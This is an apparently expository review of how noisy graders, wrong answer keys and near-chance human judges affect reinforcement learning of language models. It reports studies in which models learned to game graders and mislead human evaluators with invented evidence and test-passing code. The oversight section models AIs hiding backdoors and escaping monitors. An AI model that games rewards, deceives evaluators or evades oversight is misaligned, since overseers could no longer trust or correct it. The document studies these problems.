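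| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. At J = −0.1, the student collapsed much faster than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that its answers grew too long and were cut off, and that these answers then got a grade of zero even when they were on the right track, which pushed J down further.

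False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, which also fits the formula. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, a grader with only false negatives gives nearly uniform grades. Dividing by their smaller standard deviation produces a larger training signal for the same J. Late in training, false negatives should do more damage.

After 1,410 steps, the noisy runs were still behind the clean ones, and the team says it can't tell where they would have ended, so the experiment doesn't establish that both reach the same final performance. The lowest positive J in these results is 0.3, which corresponds to 65% accuracy on an equal mix of correct and incorrect answers.

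### "Good enough" or "destructive"

In spring 2026, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that noise reduced performance at every level tested. A month later, however, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found almost no reduction at moderate noise levels.

| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
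|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Task | Short Python programs | Math problems |
| Main kind of error | All grades in a random share of groups reversed | Wrong answer key for a share of the questions |
| Same errors on each visit | No | Yes |
| Loss with 10% errors | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Loss with 50% errors | 30 points | About 3 points on MATH-500 |
| Loss with 100% errors | Not tested | 9.8 points |

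The left column compares each run's best average test score, and the right column compares accuracy on math benchmarks. MATH-500 is a standard set of 500 problems.

At low noise the results hardly conflict. Plesner and colleagues compared runs at fixed late checkpoints and found that 20% noise lowered scores by less than one point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A loss the size of the one Zhu and Kang measured at 10% noise would fall within that interval.

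The supposedly harmless noise did far more damage at 50%, and the drop in J explains why. Reversing all the grades in a group reverses every advantage, so when a share η of the groups is reversed, the average update is J = 1 − 2η times what it would be without noise. J falls to 0.2 at 40% noise and to zero at 50%. The best score dropped from 0.900 without noise to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. The untrained model scored 0.487, so the student improved even when J was zero. Plesner and colleagues had left one signal intact, a penalty for failing to present the code in the required format.

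Random reversals average out when they are freshly drawn each time, but a wrong answer key pushes the student further in the wrong direction each time the question is repeated. J is negative on a question with a wrong key. Suppose the student answers correctly 40% of the time and gives the key's wrong answer 30% of the time. The grader then rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5. Questions with a correct key still have a perfect grader, and what the student learns from them can carry over to the questions with wrong keys.

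### How wrong the wrong answers were

Zhu and Kang began with a dataset that Shao, Li and colleagues had used in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) as an example of completely wrong answers. They checked 20 of the answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognized an equivalent form. After a fuller check using GPT-5 models and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the dataset.

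Training on the 12,769 remaining wrong keys left the student 9 points below clean training on MATH-500, no better than rewarding it just for putting its answer in a box. The wrong keys came from the base model's own mistakes, so the student matched them easily and earned 149% more reward on them than on correct keys. Using random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys was even more harmful, leaving the student 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. A random key almost never matches a correct answer but sometimes matches a wrong one, so J is slightly negative.

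None of five modified algorithms solved the problem at 50% noise. One of them was given the true error rates, but its correction assumes that errors don't depend on the question. Human mistakes also hurt training. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version than on the corrected one.

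*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes wrong answer keys that the student might produce from unreachable ones, which it can't. An unreachable key gives every answer a grade of zero, so the student learns nothing from the question but isn't misled. These keys still lowered accuracy in the paper's experiment, which had only 800 training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% on six math tests when 10% of the keys were unreachable and 36.1% when 50% were.

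The team also saw the student improve on the mislabeled problems early in training, much as image networks learn the shared pattern before memorizing the noise. They used this to repair the answer keys, replacing a key with the student's most common answer when that answer stayed the same over time and kept becoming more frequent. The score at 50% noise rose to 44.9%.

The choice of student also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the grades reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the grades were reversed for 30% of questions, where J was still 0.4. The training budget and KL penalty may explain another outlier in the review, a set of experiments in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

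### Mistakes the student can learn to trigger

So far we have assumed that the grader's error rates stay fixed, but they can change during training. If a grader accepts any wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and few answers contain it, J starts out close to 1. But because the phrase earns a reward, the student uses it more often, and the false-positive rate rises. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Egashira and colleagues in which a grader wrongly rewarded the word "python". The student's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

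Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a student can find and repeat a grader's errors matters more than how common those errors are. In one set of results they review, judges that were 81% accurate or worse left the student worse than it started, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. An 81% accurate judge is far better than chance, so J measured before training may poorly predict the outcome of training.

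Plesner and colleagues also replaced the software tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The student's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the student's score then fell while the judge's grades kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the team doesn't claim to know which errors were responsible.

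*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is not, in general, enough to detect wrong answers that the grader accepts. The paper's remedy is to add audits, which give separate feedback on whether some of the answers are correct.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues assigned rewards at random, so the grader provided no information and J was zero, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500. Correct rewards gained 29.1 points. In the June 2025 version of their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding only the answer's format gained 13.8 points, and rewarding supposedly incorrect answers gained 24.1.

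Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the model.

Shao and colleagues' explanation begins with clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% could reach 100%. Without clipping, random pushes up and down would cancel. Clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so the student does more of what it already tended to do. For this Qwen model, that included writing code as part of its reasoning, which correlated with correct answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using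 code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards produced consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

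Neither account is settled. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination and skill are distinct, since models can do well on tasks that show no sign of leaked test data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews experiments in which random rewards did not consistently improve models and sometimes made them worse. Rad and colleagues' analysis is also evidence against clipping as the main cause, because clipping has a negligible effect on the average update when updates are small.

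Part of the gain may not have required training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team found an irrelevant prompt that raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind understated how well the models did before training, and that reinforcement learning should at least beat a good prompt. A 21-point gain over a weak prompt is therefore poor evidence that the student learned to reason better. When the rewards are random, the student can't have learned anything about correctness from the grader.

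### What the student had before training

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on math, science and graph puzzles. They replaced some of the correct answer keys with the student's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong keys, most students did about as well as with all-correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science with up to 70% wrong keys, but Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles deteriorated from 50% onward.

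The students that handled noise poorly also tended to reach their maximum training reward sooner. When trained on just eight math problems, Llama 3.2 3B reached its maximum in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7. Llama's training reward in math was nearly the same regardless of the share of wrong keys. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as memorization.

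Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. In math, Llama lacked faithful reasoning. It often reached the right answer through written steps that didn't support it, as judged by another language model.

To test whether preparation before reinforcement learning could help, the team trained some copies of the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The team then fine-tuned all copies on 43,500 math problems, using either full reasoning or final solutions only. When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, fine-tuning on full reasoning without the extra text brought no meaningful improvement. Combining the two worked best, both in this test and in tests with eight training problems or with the student's own majority answer as the key.

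This is stronger evidence for the role of the prior than a comparison between model families, because every copy started from the same model. It doesn't show that faithfulness itself made the difference, since practice with full reasoning also changes the length of the student's answers and the methods it tries.

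## Would people judging superhuman work be near-chance supervisors?

Researchers study weak supervisors largely because people may one day have to supervise superhuman systems. Yet most of the supervisors described so far were small models, computer programs or simulated noise. Three steps connect those results to people:

1. Advanced AI systems will do some work that people can't check.
2. People's judgments of that work will be barely better than chance.
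3. Systems trained on those judgments will therefore run into the limits of near-chance supervision.

Each step may hold for some tasks and fail for others.

### Work that people can't check

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which people can no longer test the best models by the usual means. People may be unable to write hard enough questions, verify the reference answers, evaluate whole solutions or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. Marro and colleagues think this is already beginning.

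A test in theoretical physics came close to having people judge superhuman work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The team initially thought several of those 49 answers were wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent's answer was right every time.

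A grader using the original answer key would have rejected those correct answers. But the key was right for most of the problems, and the experts could see their mistakes once they rechecked them against a conflicting answer, so this supervision was much better than chance. The experts also already had solutions to the problems they contributed, an advantage that supervisors of superhuman work would lack.

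Whether people need such a key depends on the field. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that a computer can run a program, repeat a calculation or check a formal proof, while open-ended theory still takes a lot of work to verify. With a machine-checked proof, people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, however long the proof is. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error in the main results of a collection of ten AI advances. The formal proofs established the statements they encoded, and people had to compare those statements with the published claims.

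Superhuman ability alone therefore doesn't make work impossible to check. A system that proves theorems far beyond human ability may be easier to supervise than one whose advice on economic policy is only slightly better than a human's.

### How close to chance people get

Researchers can't score people's judgments of work when nobody knows the correct answers, so they use tasks that have known answers but are hard for the people judging them.

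*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) reviewed studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives results for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions. Skilled people from other fields tried to answer them, spending over 30 minutes online on average. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked people about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

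In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators judged a model's work before and after it was trained to win approval. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a program.

| Task | Chance | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling lies from truths | 50% | 54% |
| GPQA, skilled non-experts | 25% | 34% |
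| Stories the judges hadn't read | 50% | 60% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, unaided | 50% | 55% |
| Answers about a passage, before training | 50% | 57% to 59% |
| Answers about a passage, after training | 50% | 42% to 52% |
| Programs, before training | 50% | 69% |
| Programs, after training | 50% | 54% |

Several of these results are close to chance, though few are as close as 51%. In the lie-detection studies, people believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, was 0.08. If their errors were random, a student would need about 156 times as many labels from them as from a perfect judge. Specialists do much better in their own fields, scoring 65% on GPQA, or 74% not counting mistakes they later recognized.

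Accuracy can also vary widely between cases when the average is near chance. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018), English speakers judged whether 12 people speaking German were lying. The judges were right 45.4% of the time on average, but the share who judged a speaker correctly ranged from 18.7% to 69.9%, depending on the speaker. If the 123 judges had erred independently and at the same rate for every speaker, nearly all the shares would have fallen between 36% and 54%.

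Low average accuracy matters less if people know which cases they can judge. If a person who is right 54% of the time either knows the answer or guesses, marking the known answers makes the labels about 17 times as informative. *RMA* (2026) had mathematicians evaluate research-level proofs and told them to report uncertainty instead of guessing. Developers could then train a student only on the cases people judge reliably and hope that what it learns extends to harder ones, which Burns and colleagues call easy-to-hard generalization.

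Experts sometimes grade work even when they are unsure about it. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a grader gave an AI solution to a research-level problem a quarter of the marks without having fully read the paper it relied on, and despite finding signs that its explanation was wrong. The grader thought the model deserved some credit because the problem was so hard.

### What agreement between raters reveals

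Many chatbot answers can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers measure how often raters agree. They often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Agreement is high when the criteria are clear. Raters in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) agreed 88.9% of the time on whether an answer broke a specific rule, with a kappa of 0.76. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), weighted kappa between two experts rating chatbots' emotional support ranged from 0.80 for how well replies soothed the user to 0.40 for a quality called "Endorse".

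People often see no difference between two answers. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, their preference matched an automatic correctness score 41 times (72%). On research tasks in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI judge agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.

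These figures are well above chance, but they measure agreement rather than accuracy. If two equally accurate raters made independent errors on a two-way choice, 88.9% agreement would mean each was right about 94% of the time. Two raters who shared a mistaken rule could agree just as often but be right much less often. Average agreement also hides differences between items. Seven raters in *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 23 pairs of answers, most chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. Agreement ranged from 40% on one pair to 100% on others.

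### Help from tools and other models

People rarely have to judge difficult work unaided. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 60% to 78% when judges could question a model that had read the story, even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. When two models argued for opposite answers, accuracy reached 88%. If the errors were random, one label from a judge who had seen a debate would be worth roughly 15 unaided labels.

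The debaters in this experiment knew more than the judges but weren't necessarily better at reasoning. They could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations for the judges. A superhuman argument might depend on a chain of reasoning that judges can't check with quotations.

Marro and colleagues propose dividing the work so that people judge only small claims. Someone who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether a counterexample refutes one of its steps. Critic models search an answer for errors, and people rule on specific objections when a panel of model judges can't agree. An objection that holds up shows that the answer is wrong, but if none does, the answer may be right or the critics may have missed something. The method works only if errors leave evidence that people can check, and errors in many subjective judgments don't. Marro and colleagues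 add that people who use tools still need to understand what the tools do and whether the tools have been given the right problem.

AI checkers can also save experts' time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that proposes possible errors and then checks them separately, to remove bad solutions without losing good ones. In *QED* (2026), an AI checker approved 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. This is encouraging, but a checker that is wrong about one approval in six would still have a perfect record over 17 approvals about 5% of the time.

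A checker may not need to be as capable as the best models. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging competition-level proofs, but up to 25% less consistent when judging the same proof repeatedly. More specific instructions elicited much of the ability the smaller models had seemed to lack.

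### When help turns into deference

Advice can make people more accurate without making them better supervisors. Recchia and colleagues' participants answered each two-choice question, discussed it with an OpenAI model and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The model's answers, collected beforehand, were correct on 75% of the questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they would have done better by always giving the model's answer.

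Participants did worst where supervision mattered most, on questions the model had answered wrongly. Each saw one such question, and only 72 of the 192 (37.5%) got it right. They answered about 82% of the other questions correctly. As graders of the model's answers, they would therefore have accepted about 82% of the correct ones and 62.5% of the wrong ones, for a J of about 0.2. Someone who accepted every answer would have been 75% accurate with a J of zero.

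Showing participants arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Part of that success seemed to come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

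Persuasive wrong answers make the problem worse. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was selected to be more persuasive. When two debaters argued for opposing answers, selecting for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the correct answer more.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models to produce answers that a reward model predicted people would rate highly. For programs, they replaced the reward model with a simple test. Training raised human evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the work was correct.

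With the reward model built for the reading task, evaluators' accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, well below chance, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. If half of the trained model's answers were right, J would be about −0.17, and further training on these evaluators' grades would favor wrong answers.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write code that passed the simple tests people tried. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and set strict time limits. Evaluators with more time might have judged more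 accurately.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. They modeled oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, a system trying to evade the Guard. Language models played both roles, so the results don't measure how people would perform.

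Each model received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it 9%. Unlike accuracy against random errors, success against an opponent in this model has no floor at one half.

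Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability. In their model, a player needs some minimum ability to play at all. Above that, its rating rises in a straight line until it plays so well that more ability doesn't help. The slopes depend on the game. In debates, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. In a game where one model hid malicious behavior in code and another looked for it, ability helped the hider more. But stronger hiders mainly wrote more working backdoors, which weren't harder to spot.

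A chain of overseers might bridge a large gap in ability. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities for each step.

Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched, oversight succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. If the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage at equal ability, oversight succeeds 50% of the time in one step and 58% in two. In this example, using two steps helps only when the game favors the overseer.

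Using ratings from their four games, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game with one hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden behavior in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would win half of all single debates, so the debate figure is less reassuring than it looks. All the figures describe contests in which the stronger model tries to defeat its overseer, which a superhuman system might not do, so they can't be read as the accuracy of human labels.

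### Random noise or shared mistakes

Even if people are near chance, the number of labels a student needs depends on the kind of errors people make. Errors from personal habits or momentary lapses average out over enough labels from different people, but errors that most people make about the same item don't, as with the correlated voters described earlier.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Four annotators had judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and two months later they reviewed their own and one another's labels and explanations.

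Whether errors varied mainly between items or between annotators depended on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the annotators' consensus, differences between items explained about 80% of the variation that their model assigned to items, annotators and rounds. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. When they instead counted labels that annotators later rejected themselves, differences between annotators explained most of this variation and differences between items explained almost none. They concluded that stable personal interpretations explained the disagreement better than a single shared truth did.

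Both measures are inconclusive. Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of the annotations, so some link between ambiguity and errors was likely. A comparison with the consensus can't detect a mistake that most annotators made.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gives some support to the view that errors differ from person to person. An AI judge's scores followed the average of 16 experts' scores more closely than the experts' scores followed one another. We would expect this if averaging removed each expert's individual quirks, but averaging would not remove any mistakes the experts shared.

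Lie detection is a clearer case of shared error. Law and colleagues found that differences between speakers had a reliability of 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while differences in the judges' skill had a reliability of only 0.15. People also tend to use the same cues. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. The errors might act as random noise for a student that couldn't recognize those cues, but a model trained on large amounts of human writing could probably recognize them.

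The programming evaluators' errors also overlapped heavily. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between a person's rating of a program and its actual correctness. The correlation between two people's ratings was 0.63, but it should have been about 0.24 (0.49²) if their errors were independent.

Those shared judgments were also easy to imitate. As a cheap substitute for human ratings during training, the team rewarded any program that passed its two simplest available tests. The results of this rule correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's ratings. If evaluators are close to chance, a student could learn to copy such a simple rule well before it learned which programs were correct.
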